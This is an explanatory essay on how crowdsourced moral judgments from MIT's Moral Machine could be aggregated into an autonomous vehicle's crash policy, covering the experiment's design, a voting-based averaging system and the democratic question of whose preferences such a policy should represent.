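# Whose preferences should an autonomous vehicle's ethics policy represent? Target population and norm mismatch

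## What is being asked when the public votes on a car's crash decisions?

An autonomous vehicle is one that drives without a human controlling it at that moment. It can face an unavoidable-crash dilemma, in which every available manoeuvre harms someone and the vehicle's choice determines who is harmed. Some researchers have proposed settling that choice in advance by collecting many people's judgments and combining them into one policy. The largest collection of such judgments comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened in June 2016.

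In one dilemma from the site, the brakes of an autonomous vehicle fail with a man, a woman and a boy inside. Ahead, two elderly men and an elderly woman are crossing the road against a "do not cross" signal. The car will kill the three pedestrians if it stays on course, or hit a barrier and kill the three passengers if it swerves. The visitor has to click on one of the two outcomes.

A human driver in that position would react in a fraction of a second, but a manufacturer determines the car's response long before the crash, because the software will do something when the brakes fail, whether or not an engineer ever thought about elderly jaywalkers. The car's behavior may therefore reflect someone's moral view, and it is not obvious why that view should be the engineer's.

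### Why a manufacturer or regulator might ask

The best-known reason for consulting the public is practical. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, wrote that manufacturers and regulators need to be consistent, avoid public outrage and not put off buyers, and that these aims may conflict. All three then joined the larger team that built the Moral Machine. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, that team (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) argued that autonomous vehicles will spread only if consumers switch to them and the wider public accepts them on the roads, and that people who reject the cars' ethics will do neither. Even a solution that every ethicist accepted would therefore be useless if citizens opted out because of it. The team concluded only that policymakers should know what the public thinks, and may still decide against it.

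There is some evidence that people who reject a rule would also refuse a car that follows it. In one survey, Bonnefon and colleagues asked 393 US residents how likely they were to buy an autonomous vehicle if the government required it to minimise casualties, even if that meant sacrificing its own passengers. The median answer was 21 on a scale up to 100, compared with 59 for a car without that regulation. The researchers warned that the public had only just begun to consider the issue and that these opinions might not last.

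But another survey in the same series weakens the argument. Of its 182 participants, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Many people seem to morally approve of a car they would not buy. The Moral Machine's question, "What should the self-driving car do?", collects moral judgments. Predicting purchases or protests would require asking about those as well.

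Buying may also matter less than it did in 2016. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had opened its service in 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and had roughly 4,000 cars in October (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Its passengers hail cars instead of buying them, and pedestrians don't choose whether to encounter them. For a fleet like this, the argument from acceptance depends mostly on whether the people of a city will tolerate the cars.

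Another reason to ask the public is what Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the procedural justification: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so designers should not impose their own ethics on everyone else. On this view, which does not depend on sales, the pedestrian's opinion counts even if she could never delay the technology.

Regulators already consult the public about autonomous vehicles, though on less dramatic questions than crash decisions. In June 2026 the British government opened a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on draft safety principles for self-driving vehicles, and any member of the public could respond. The main proposal was that the vehicles should be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard covers driving in general and does not rank potential victims. The transport ministry had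 also commissioned six workshops in three locations to find out what people thought of it.

Awad and colleagues call the frequency of dilemmas like the one with the failed brakes extremely hard to estimate, and argue that society needs an agreed rule however rare they are. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) adds that the same trade-off appears in ordinary driving, spread thinly over millions of miles. A car between a truck and a cyclist shifts risk from one party to another by moving slightly to one side. Suppose conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program would cut this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both save 80 lives, so someone still has to choose between them. As the researchers acknowledge, the Moral Machine's answers do not settle that choice, because its respondents judged certain deaths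 rather than small risks.

### How the Moral Machine collected its answers

Visitors saw pictures of the two outcomes and clicked on the one they preferred. A button brought up a written description of the characters and what would happen to them. Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six attributes, with two dilemmas for each: species (humans or pets), number of lives, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. The thirteenth was entirely random.

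The software also randomised three attributes in every dilemma, bringing the total to nine: whether a group would die if the car stayed on course or if it swerved, whether its members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each side had one to five characters from a set of 20, which included a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat. Excluding the entirely random dilemmas, there were about 26 million possible combinations.

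Each scenario offered exactly two options, and slowing down was never one of them. Awad and colleagues explain that the designers did this so that participants could not choose a fully satisfying answer. It also meant that a visitor who believed a car should ignore people's age could not enter that view and had to choose one of the two outcomes. The scenarios also left out uncertainty, since the car recognised every child as a child and everyone it hit died.

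After 13 dilemmas, visitors saw a summary of their choices next to the average of other users, which they could share on social media. From October 2016 the site also offered an optional survey on age, gender, income, education, politics and religion, which 492,921 people filled in. By March 2017 the team had translated the site from English into nine more languages. Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They put the number of respondents at 2.3 million, an average of about 17 decisions each.

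### How to read the results

The opening dilemma shows why a single click is hard to interpret. The pedestrians are older than the passengers, they are breaking the law, and the car spares the passengers by doing nothing. A visitor who clicks "stay" may care about any one of these facts. To separate them, the researchers computed an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each attribute. It measures how much that attribute changes the probability that a character is spared, averaged over all the other attributes. For age:

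AMCE = (share of younger groups spared) − (share of older groups spared)

This works because of random assignment. Over many dilemmas, neither the younger nor the older group has a systematic advantage in where it stands or what the car does by default. The data were reweighted where the design made some situations more common than others.

If respondents spare the younger group in 745 of 1,000 dilemmas between a younger and an older group, they spare the older group in the other 255. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is then 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49, which is the worldwide figure for age. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the attribute has no systematic effect (Kim, Kwon et al., 2025, *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*). Because respondents must spare one side, an AMCE of *a* means they chose the side with that attribute in a share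 (1 + *a*)/2 of cases. The AMCE for staying on course was 0.06, so respondents preferred inaction in about 53% of cases.

The table gives the direction of all nine worldwide preferences, with the strongest at the top.

| Attribute | Respondents tended to prefer | Over |
|---|---|---|
| Species | sparing humans | sparing pets |
| Number of lives | sparing more | sparing fewer |
| Age | sparing the young | sparing the elderly |
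| Law | sparing those who cross legally | sparing jaywalkers |
| Social status | sparing executives | sparing homeless people |
| Fitness | sparing the fit | sparing the large |
| Gender | sparing women | sparing men |
| Relation to the vehicle | sparing pedestrians | sparing passengers |
| Intervention | staying on course | swerving |

The first three stand well apart from the rest, and Awad and colleagues suggest them as building blocks for a discussion of machine ethics. "Young" means "younger", because the age dilemmas set children against adults and adults against the elderly, as well as children against the elderly. The size of the effect also depends on the design. The two sides in an age dilemma always differed in age, which made age more noticeable. In the entirely random dilemmas, the probability of being spared was only 0.15 higher for a lone girl than for a lone adult. The researchers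 expected that adding an equal number of dilemmas between similar groups would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species.

An AMCE also does not show how opinion is distributed. A value of 0.49 could come from a population in which about three quarters of people always spare the younger group and the rest always spare the older. It could instead come from one in which everyone spares the younger group about three times out of four, depending on the scenario's other details. A policymaker would probably want to treat these two populations differently.

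The estimate of the age effect is precise, with a standard error of 0.0008 and a usual 95% margin of less than 0.002 either way. That margin covers only random noise among the people who played, so it would be just as small if those people differed greatly from everybody else.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

The nine numbers still have to be turned into a policy. Baum argues that anyone who wants a machine to follow society's views must first make three decisions, because society has no single view to discover.

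*Standing* is the right to have one's views counted in the procedure that sets the policy. Baum gives the example of a car that learns its driving style from its occupants, who may like to travel fast. People outside the car breathe its exhaust but have no say in how it drives.

*Measurement* means finding out what those people think. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copies her driving will speed, while one that follows her questionnaire answers will save energy. One could argue that either car follows her real view.

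*Aggregation* combines many individual views into one. Even simple majority voting can fail to do this. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses to another by majority vote.

Designers have to make these decisions themselves, because the procedure cannot start without them. Baum compares this with the history of voting rights in the United States, where women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. A designer who turns to the public to avoid moral choices therefore has to make several first.

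The worldwide Moral Machine analysis gave standing to whoever visited the site, measured their preferences through forced choices between two pictures, and aggregated them by averaging over all decisions. A visitor who played five sessions therefore counted about five times as much as one who played a single session. To check whether this mattered, Awad and colleagues kept only each user's first complete session, and the effects kept the same direction and order.

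Other researchers have made other choices with the same data. One team built a voting system on the answers of 1.3 million people. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) gives each of 137 countries one vote, whatever its population. It drops countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios, so a country can lose its vote because too few of its residents took part. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, uses the worldwide averages as the measure of "human preferences" and scores 75 configurations of language models by their distance from those averages.

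### From the website to the road

The phrase "human preferences" doesn't specify whose preferences count. The *target population* is the set of people whose preferences a policy is meant to represent. It could be the car's buyers, the residents of one city or all of humanity, and choosing among them is a moral and political decision. The Moral Machine's respondents are a *self-selected sample*, meaning they chose to take part rather than being drawn at random from a known population. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer. They add that the sample is arguably close to the tech-savvy internet users who are likely to adopt driverless cars early. Even if that is true, it only helps if the policy should represent early adopters, and pedestrians might disagree that it should.

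The gap between the sample and the public is one of three ways a policy built on such answers can go wrong. Another is a gap between the answers and the norms people actually hold. An *elicited norm* is the moral rule that a survey or experiment attributes to its respondents. A forced choice between two pictures can produce an elicited norm that few respondents would endorse as a rule for real traffic. A larger or more representative sample would not fix this, because everyone in it would face the same forced choice.

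The remaining gap is between one society and another. The *deploying society* is the people and institutions of the place where the vehicles drive. There is a *norm mismatch* when the elicited norms in the policy differ from the norms that society holds. Countries in the Moral Machine data differ in how strongly their respondents favour the young, among other things. Even if researchers averaged sincere, well-considered answers from a perfect random sample of the world's adults, cars that followed that average in Osaka could weigh a child against a grandmother in a way that most people there reject.

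## How were the answers of 1.3 million people turned into one policy?

The nine worldwide averages describe what visitors to the Moral Machine chose, but they don't determine whether a car should hit two jaywalking adults on one side of the road or a child on the other. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) presents a system that makes such choices. Given any set of possible outcomes, it picks the one that the respondents as a group supposedly find least bad.

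The researchers proposed aggregating people's opinions on dilemmas because engineers cannot program a car with the correct ethical principles. Ethicists have argued about those principles for centuries, and nobody has written them down in a form a computer could use. The researchers meant the system only for cases where every technical way of avoiding a crash has failed and the law does not settle what the car should do.

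### From clicks to a score

The system has four steps. In the first, people repeatedly choose between two outcomes. For this step, the team used existing Moral Machine data: 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. The system describes every outcome by 23 numbers, called features. Twenty count the characters of each type, one gives the total number of characters, and the other two record whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally. No feature records whether the car stays on course or swerves, so the system cannot represent someone who believes a car should never steer into a bystander.

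In the second step, a computer learns a *preference vector* for each voter. This is a list of weights, written β, that says how much the voter values each feature. Multiplying every feature of an outcome x by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, β·x. The model assumes that how good an outcome seems to the voter, its utility U, varies from moment to moment around this score:

U(x) ~ N(β·x, ½)

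In words, the utility follows a bell curve with mean β·x and variance ½. The voter picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The two variances add up to 1, so the probability of choosing x over z is

P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84% and a difference of 2 gives 98%. Maximum likelihood estimation then finds the weights that make the voter's answers most probable.

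The third step averages the vectors of all N voters into one summary vector:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

A car can't run 1.3 million separate models in the split second an emergency allows, so the researchers wanted a single summary of them. Ideally, the summary's predicted rankings would be as close as possible to the mean of the rankings predicted for the individual voters. The researchers found no straightforward way to compute such a summary, so they matched average utilities instead and proved that the mean vector gives the best match for every possible outcome.

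In the last step, during the emergency, the car computes β̄·x for each available outcome and chooses the one with the highest value, without holding or simulating a vote.

### Two voters against one

An invented example shows a possible effect of averaging. Each outcome is described by the number of people, children and lawfully crossing pedestrians spared, in that order. A car can spare either two jaywalking adults, x = (2, 0, 0), or one child crossing legally, z = (1, 1, 1). There are three voters.

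| Voter | Weights (people, children, lawful pedestrians) | Score of x minus score of z | Chance of choosing x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 | +0.6 | 73% |
| B | 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | +0.3 | 62% |
| C | 0.2, 1.0, 0.9 | −1.7 | 4% |
| Average vector | 0.67, 0.50, 0.43 | −0.27 | 39% |

Two of the three voters, A and B, favour sparing the adults. C's preference for sparing the child is stronger than theirs combined, so the child scores higher under the average vector and the car spares the child.

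Each voter's vector enters the average once, but voters with larger weights have more influence on its direction. Giving strong preferences more influence may seem reasonable, but strength is estimated here from consistency, with no direct measure of how much anyone cares. C has large weights because C would answer this dilemma the same way 96 times out of 100. Someone who applies a rigid rule in two seconds will therefore get larger weights, and move the average further, than someone who thinks hard and finds most dilemmas close.

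Averaging does not generally protect minorities, even though the lone voter wins here. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analysed the same averaging step and found that a minority group tends to win less than its proportional share of disputed cases.

### Why the voting rules agree

There are many rules for aggregating votes, and they often produce different results. Plurality picks the option that the most voters rank first. The Borda count gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, so with five options, first place earns four points, second place three, and so on down to zero. Copeland's rule counts how many other options an option beats by majority. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule hardly matters once there is a single summary model, and this theorem is why the system has "voting" in its name.

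Their proof relies on a relation they call *swap-dominance*. The six possible rankings of three options, a, b and c, form three pairs that differ only in that a and b are swapped: abc and bac, acb and bca, cab and cba. If the ranking with a ahead of b is at least as common as the other in every pair, then a swap-dominates b. This condition is much stronger than a simple majority for a over b.

Suppose a rule ignores who cast which vote, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Suppose also that it chooses b and rejects a, even though a swap-dominates b. Changing each surplus ranking that has a ahead into its twin with b ahead helps b and hurts a, so a must still lose. But the new set of votes is the old one with the names a and b exchanged, so a rule that treats options alike must now choose a, which is a contradiction. Therefore, when a swap-dominates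 b, no such rule can choose b without also choosing a.

In the summary model, this relation holds between any two options, so all the options can be placed in a single order. Their utilities follow bell curves of the same width that differ only in their centres, so the option with the higher score is always more likely to rank above the other, wherever the other options fall. The option with the highest score therefore wins or ties for first place under plurality, Borda, Copeland and most other familiar rules, and it can be found by computing one score per option instead of holding an election.

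But real voters may not line up this way, as Baum shows with an example of three people whose majority preferences run in a circle. Voters in the model do line up because the third step replaces them with a single average voter, whose only inconsistency is random. The averaging therefore removes the disagreements that make voting rules produce different results before any rule is applied.

Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extended the result to two weaker and more familiar ways for one option to beat another: a majority prefers it, or it takes higher positions across the rankings. If voters may have any preferences, seven well-known rules fail the majority version of the test. With models like the one above, many rules pass and choose the same option. Fioravanti and colleagues suggest that a designer can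 then defend a car's decision by pointing to the merits of all these rules. This defence justifies how the decision was derived from the summary of voters' preferences, but not how that summary was produced.

The single order has another advantage, which Noothigattu and colleagues call stability. Suppose half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. The Borda count picks x. If u and v then become unavailable, it picks y, although no voter's ranking has changed. A car would be hard to defend if its choice between two groups of pedestrians depended on a third option it was not going to take. The researchers proved that their system's choice cannot reverse in this way.

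### What the tests measured

The researchers tested the learning step and the averaging step separately. For the learning step they needed voters whose true preferences they knew, so they generated artificial ones. In each test they checked whether the winner computed from the learned vectors matched the winner computed from the true ones. They started with 20 voters, five options and 10 features, then varied each number in turn.

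| Setting | Match with 30 comparisons per voter | Match with 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| Basic setting | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters instead of 20 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 options instead of 5 | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features instead of 10 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

More features make learning harder. The Moral Machine data have 23 features and only about 14 comparisons per voter, so the individual vectors are probably much worse than those in the last row. But there are 1.3 million voters instead of 20, and a typical dilemma has two options instead of five. Both differences make it easier to find the right winner.

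The artificial voters also followed the model's assumptions exactly, which real people may not do. Nobody could run the same test on the real data, because nobody knows which outcome the 1.3 million respondents would collectively choose in a new dilemma.

The researchers tested the averaging step on 3,000 generated dilemmas, using the vectors learned from the real data in place of the voters. For each dilemma, they repeatedly drew a voter at random and a ranking from that voter's model, then applied the Borda count to all the rankings. The summary vector gave the same winner in 98.2% of cases with two options, falling gradually to 95.1% with ten.

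These results show that averaging loses little of the information in the fitted models. But the summary could agree with those models 98.2% of the time even if the models were badly wrong about everyone, so the results do not show that 98.2% of the car's decisions would match what the respondents want, let alone what any country's public wants.

The benchmark can also override a majority. In the example with voters A, B and C, the drawn rankings would favour x in only about 46% of cases, the mean of 73%, 62% and 4%. The benchmark would therefore pick z, although A and B prefer x, and the test would record agreement with the average vector. If all three voters had weights twice as large, meaning the same priorities but more consistent answers, A and B would choose x 88% and 73% of the time and C almost never, which gives a mean of 54%. The benchmark would then switch to x, while the average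 vector would still pick z. They would differ because a probability cannot go below zero, which limits C's influence on the benchmark but not on the average vector.

Such conflicts arise only when voters disagree strongly, and the Moral Machine data may contain few voters who do. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) compared five aggregation methods on three collections of preferences, one of them from the Moral Machine. The voters' vectors were fairly similar, and all five methods worked about equally well. The methods diverged only after the researchers selected subsets of voters who disagreed more. The 98.2% may therefore be due as much to the similarity of the fitted vectors as to the quality of averaging.

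### Too few answers per person

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few to model a voter accurately. A more basic problem is that, with 14 answers and 23 weights, many different weight vectors will often reproduce every answer a person gave. Multiplying any of these vectors by ten makes the same answers more probable, so maximum likelihood alone has no finite best solution for such a voter. Anyone fitting the model has to limit the weights somehow, and Noothigattu and colleagues do not describe a limit, even though it affects how much each voter influences the average.

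One remedy is to let voters inform each other's models. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, assumed that people who share a culture also share, to some degree, a moral outlook. In their hierarchical model, each person's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution around a group norm:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here wᵢ is the vector of person i, w_g is the norm of group g, and Σ_g describes how widely members differ and which weights tend to go together. The model estimates all three at once. If someone has answered only a few dilemmas, their estimated weights stay close to the group norm, which has less influence as their answers accumulate. If people who value infants highly usually value pregnant women highly too, the model can also use answers about one to estimate the weight of the other. The team also reduced the number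 of weights by describing the characters through 18 broader features such as "female", "old" and "doctor".

To illustrate the model, Kim and colleagues fitted it to 1,287 answers from 99 Danish respondents and obtained a Danish norm along with individual vectors that differed visibly from it. They then tested the model on 10,000 respondents from the website, using each person's first eight answers to predict the other five. Its predictions became steadily more accurate as the group grew from 4 to 128 people. A version that treated each person separately did not improve, because it did not use other people's answers. The full model also did better than versions that gave everyone the same weights.

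In a further check, 1,727 respondents in the United States took longer over dilemmas in which the model predicted they were about equally likely to choose either option. This suggests that the fitted weights reflect something real about how hard a choice is.

The remedy depends, however, on how the researcher defines the group. Kim and colleagues mention a country, a culture or a region as possibilities, and in the prediction test they treated each sample of respondents as one group. A person with unusual views and few answers will look more conventional than they are, by an amount that depends on whom the researcher has grouped them with. Kim and colleagues did not address aggregation and pointed to the voting system for that step.

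Another remedy is to ask each person more questions. In a related system for allocating donated food, many voters answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

### Which errors cancel out

Visitors to the website may have been poorly informed or may have clicked without much thought. Noothigattu and colleagues accept this, but believe that much of the resulting noise cancels out when the system averages over so many people. Whether it does depends on the kind of error. A voter's fitted vector can be written as

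fitted vector = true vector + personal error + shared error

Personal errors point in different directions for different people. If they are independent and zero on average, the typical error in the average is one person's typical error divided by the square root of the number of voters. With 1.3 million voters, a typical personal error of 1.0 in some weight leaves an error of about 0.001 in the average. For example, a visitor's habit of always clicking on the left-hand picture favours no character over any other, because the website switched the two outcomes between left and right at random.

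An error that all voters share stays in the average at full size, however many people vote. The pictures can cause such an error. Awad and colleagues found that the characters' attributes had larger effects when respondents had opened the written description of a scenario, which suggests that others sometimes missed who was in it. If people notice how many figures there are but miss that one is a doctor, the average will give too little weight to doctors.

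Another shared error comes from the formula, which adds up weights, so anything present on both sides drops out of the comparison. If a car must choose between a girl and an old woman, adding a woman to each side should change nothing. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, found that it does change people's choices when the girl's side is crossing illegally. Respondents were more forgiving of a child alone than of a child with an adult, perhaps because they expect the adult to know better. In a separate experiment designed to check this, the predicted difference appeared in three of four comparisons. Every voter who follows the additive formula would treat the two dilemmas alike, so no mixture of such voters could produce this pattern.

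The same researchers measured how much accuracy an additive formula loses, using about 15 million Moral Machine decisions between groups of pedestrians. An additive model that included penalties for swerving and for jaywalking predicted 75.6% of choices correctly, compared with 76.8% for a neural network that could combine the features in any way. The difference is small overall but concentrated in particular kinds of dilemma. When the car could hit a jaywalking human by staying on course or a lawfully crossing animal by swerving, the two penalties together could outweigh the value the model assigned to a human life. In one dilemma with 2,541 responses, the model predicted that 70% of people would choose an outcome that only 30% chose. A car that followed such a model would make the same error in every dilemma of that kind.

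Noothigattu and colleagues also question the list of features, a problem that averaging cannot fix. They ask whether gender and profession should play any part in deciding who lives, and note that the data omit probabilities and degrees of harm. They attribute several of these weaknesses to their first version rather than to the approach. Later versions could use a richer formula, or summarise the voters by several typical vectors instead of one. They could also add ethical or legal principles that override the vote, which would then decide only the cases those principles do not cover.

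### How a country's weight depends on its visitors

The system's authors describe its output as the choice of "society (as represented by the voters whose preferences were elicited in Step I)". The phrase in brackets decides who the target population is. Nobody argued for that population. It follows from dividing by N. Grouping the voters by country makes this easier to see:

β̄ = sum over all countries c of (n_c / N) · β̄_c

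Here n_c is the number of respondents from country c, and β̄_c is their average vector. A country's weight is its share of the website's respondents, regardless of its population, how many cars it has, or whether anyone plans to sell autonomous cars there.

These shares are very unequal. In *Reporting Summary*, a form that accompanies the main Moral Machine paper, Rahwan (2018) reports between 101 and 448,125 respondents for each country in the team's comparison of countries. If the voting system used that dataset, the country with the most respondents would have about 4,400 times the weight of the one with the fewest. If respondents in the first country favoured x over z by an average score difference of 0.1, barely more than indifference, those in the second would need to favour z by an average of more than 400 to balance them, when a difference of 3 already means near certainty.

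Awad and colleagues recognise the problem in their own worldwide averages, where visitors from the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France make up an especially large part of the sample. They consider three ways to weight countries. The first is to keep the sample as it is, assuming the visitors represent the people who matter for the purpose. The second is to weight all countries equally, which would give Luxembourg as much say as China. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* later did this by giving each country one vote. The third is to weight countries by population, which would give China and India far more influence than they have in the sample. Awad and colleagues call each option "both justifiable and open to criticism". The second and third also require each country's test-takers to resemble the rest of its population.

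## Whose preferences should the policy represent?

Weighting the Moral Machine's countries by visitors, by population or equally can give three different policies, but all three would have a car follow the views of the whole world. Officials in a city about to admit robotaxis might see no reason to consider the views of people on other continents, and might question whether all the city's own residents should count equally. There are serious arguments for at least five target populations: the people who buy or ride in the cars, everyone who uses the same roads, the citizens of the jurisdiction, a group of informed stakeholders, and all of humanity.

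In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on making machines follow human values. They found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. They add that the field hardly addresses whose values a system should follow.

### One person as judge, buyer and citizen

Manufacturers have a reason to ask their customers first. If autonomous vehicles crash less often than human drivers, a crash rule that deters buyers could cause more deaths than it prevents, because people would keep driving more dangerous cars. Bonnefon and colleagues raise this possibility. A customer also pays for the car and trusts it with her life, which seems to give her some say in what it does.

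Their surveys, however, show that what people would buy differs from what they think is right. The six surveys ran between June and November 2015 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. All participants lived in the United States and received 25 cents. The researchers excluded those who failed a simple attention check, typically about 10%.

In the survey where 76% preferred to sacrifice one passenger for ten pedestrians, respondents also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties). The median answer was 85. Approval of sacrificing the passenger depended on how many people it would save. In a second survey of 451 people, only 23% on average approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

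In a third survey, 259 people imagined riding in the car themselves, some of them with a family member. Even those with a relative on board rated the morality of the sacrifice above the midpoint, with a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 66 out of 100. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19, compared with 50 for one that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

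A fourth survey asked about other people's cars as well. Its 267 participants divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, according to how moral each one was, how comfortable they were with other cars using it, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. An algorithm that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for likelihood of buying.

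Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People would like other cars to minimise deaths, but each person has a reason to buy one that does not. A policy that represented buyers would therefore give them the cars they want for themselves and fill the roads with cars that many of them think less moral.

Most people did not support a law that would solve the problem. In a fifth survey, of 376 people, average agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. It was highest for algorithms that saved ten lives, with a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 46 out of 100. The same person can give different answers when judging what is right, choosing a car to buy and deciding what the law should require, so anyone who runs such a survey has to decide which of these to ask about.

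The participants were not necessarily representative of Americans, so the exact numbers may not mean much. But the gap between what participants considered moral and what they would buy appeared in both surveys that measured the two together.

Another objection to the buyers' claim does not depend on any survey. A crash rule divides risk between people inside and outside the car, but a policy based on buyers' preferences counts only the preferences of people who expect to be inside.

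### Everyone the cars might hit

The *all-affected principle* in democratic theory captures this objection. Under this principle, people should have influence over decisions that affect them. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, defends a version in which people have more influence the more a decision affects them. He writes that the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, is no business of Icelanders, but that the hair spray Waco's teachers use might be if it destroys the ozone layer. For autonomous vehicles, the principle favours representing everyone who uses the roads where the cars drive, including pedestrians who will never ride in one.

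An invented town of 100,000 residents shows how much the choice of whose preferences to represent can matter. Of these residents, 10,000 ride in robotaxis, 60,000 drive their own cars and 30,000 mostly walk. In a survey, 70% of the riders, 40% of the drivers and 20% of the walkers want the cars to give passengers priority. Riders bear 5% of the injury risk in crashes involving robotaxis, drivers 35% and walkers 60%.

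| Who counts | Calculation | Share in favour of passenger priority |
|---|---|---|
| Riders only | 7,000 of 10,000 | 70% |
| Every resident equally | (7,000 + 24,000 + 6,000) of 100,000 | 37% |
| Residents weighted by crash risk | 0.05 × 70% + 0.35 × 40% + 0.60 × 20% | 29.5% |

The residents' answers are the same in all three rows. Counting all residents instead of only riders reverses the majority, and weighting by risk makes the new majority larger. With these weights, each walker counts four times as much as a rider. If the other two groups' risks stayed in the same proportion, riders would have to bear more than 53% of the risk for the weighted result to favour them.

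Such weights are problematic because risk depends on the policy. If the cars protect their passengers, the passengers bear less risk and so lose influence over the rule that protects them. Arrhenius discusses a similar objection from the political theorist David Miller, who argued that the principle is circular because nobody can tell whom a decision affects until they know its outcome. Arrhenius replies that people have a stake whenever the available options would affect them differently, whichever option is chosen.

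His reply gives a different way to weight the town's residents. Suppose that over ten years, one rider and four walkers would die under a rule favouring passengers, while three riders and two walkers would die under the opposite rule. The choice shifts two deaths between riders and walkers and leaves drivers' risk unchanged, so riders and walkers have equal stakes and drivers have none. Weighted by stake, support for passenger priority is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%.

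Weighting people by risk gives 29.5% if we count all the risk that the cars impose on a group, and 45% if we count only the part that this decision can change. The second method is closer to what Arrhenius means, but it leaves 60,000 drivers without a vote and requires someone to forecast the deaths under each rule before anyone is consulted. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that the principle excludes people as well as including them, and that if rights to participate rest on people's interests, it is not obvious that those rights should be equal.

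A more basic objection is that having a stake in a decision does not always entitle someone to make it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her answer matters greatly to all five, but nobody thinks they should vote on it. Arrhenius answers that influence can take many forms, and that here the woman should have a veto while the suitors may only try to persuade her.

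Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, finds replies of this kind unsatisfying. She gives the example of a university appointment, where the applicants have a great deal at stake but get no vote. She argues that the interests of affected people bear more on *how* to make a decision than on *who* should make it, and that even this has exceptions. On this view, a regulator might have to protect pedestrians without having to poll them. The comparison is imperfect because pedestrians, unlike job applicants, don't choose to be involved. But Valentini's distinction matters for people who cannot take part in a poll.

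### Voting on who may vote

Designers can't settle whose preferences to count by a vote alone, because someone must first decide who may vote. This is part of what philosophers call the *boundary problem*, the question of who should have a right to take part in which decisions. If only the town's 10,000 riders vote on whether to include the walkers, they may well refuse, but a vote of all 100,000 residents would already include the walkers.

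The political theorist Frederick Whelan, whom Arrhenius quotes, concluded that the all-affected principle demands something impossible. He argued that someone must determine who the affected people are before they can vote. If that decision also requires a democratic vote, it needs its own list of voters, and so on without end. Arrhenius's earlier paper, *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, suggested that the regress has an obvious end when the list includes everybody. Arrhenius later dropped this suggestion because nothing guarantees that each round of voting will admit more people than the last.

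In both papers, his main reply is that nobody has to settle the list by voting. Finding out whom a decision affects requires a theory of which interests matter and evidence about each option's consequences. People can argue about both without an election, just as they argue about whether a theory of democracy is correct.

This stops the regress, but someone still has to choose the theory. Baum makes this point about machines, arguing that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out". A procedure for collecting people's views may include the question of who should have standing, but how it handles that question depends on how the designers set it up.

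Baum therefore accepts only a weaker form of the procedural justification, in which consulting people can reduce how far designers impose their own views but cannot prevent it altogether. These designers could be legislators rather than a company's engineers. A legislature could draw up the list of voters, but its own members were elected under an earlier decision about who could vote.

### Children and visitors

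Some people the cars might hit cannot answer a survey. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, as Baum notes, and elections routinely exclude children. He thinks excluding them may not matter much if their parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children.

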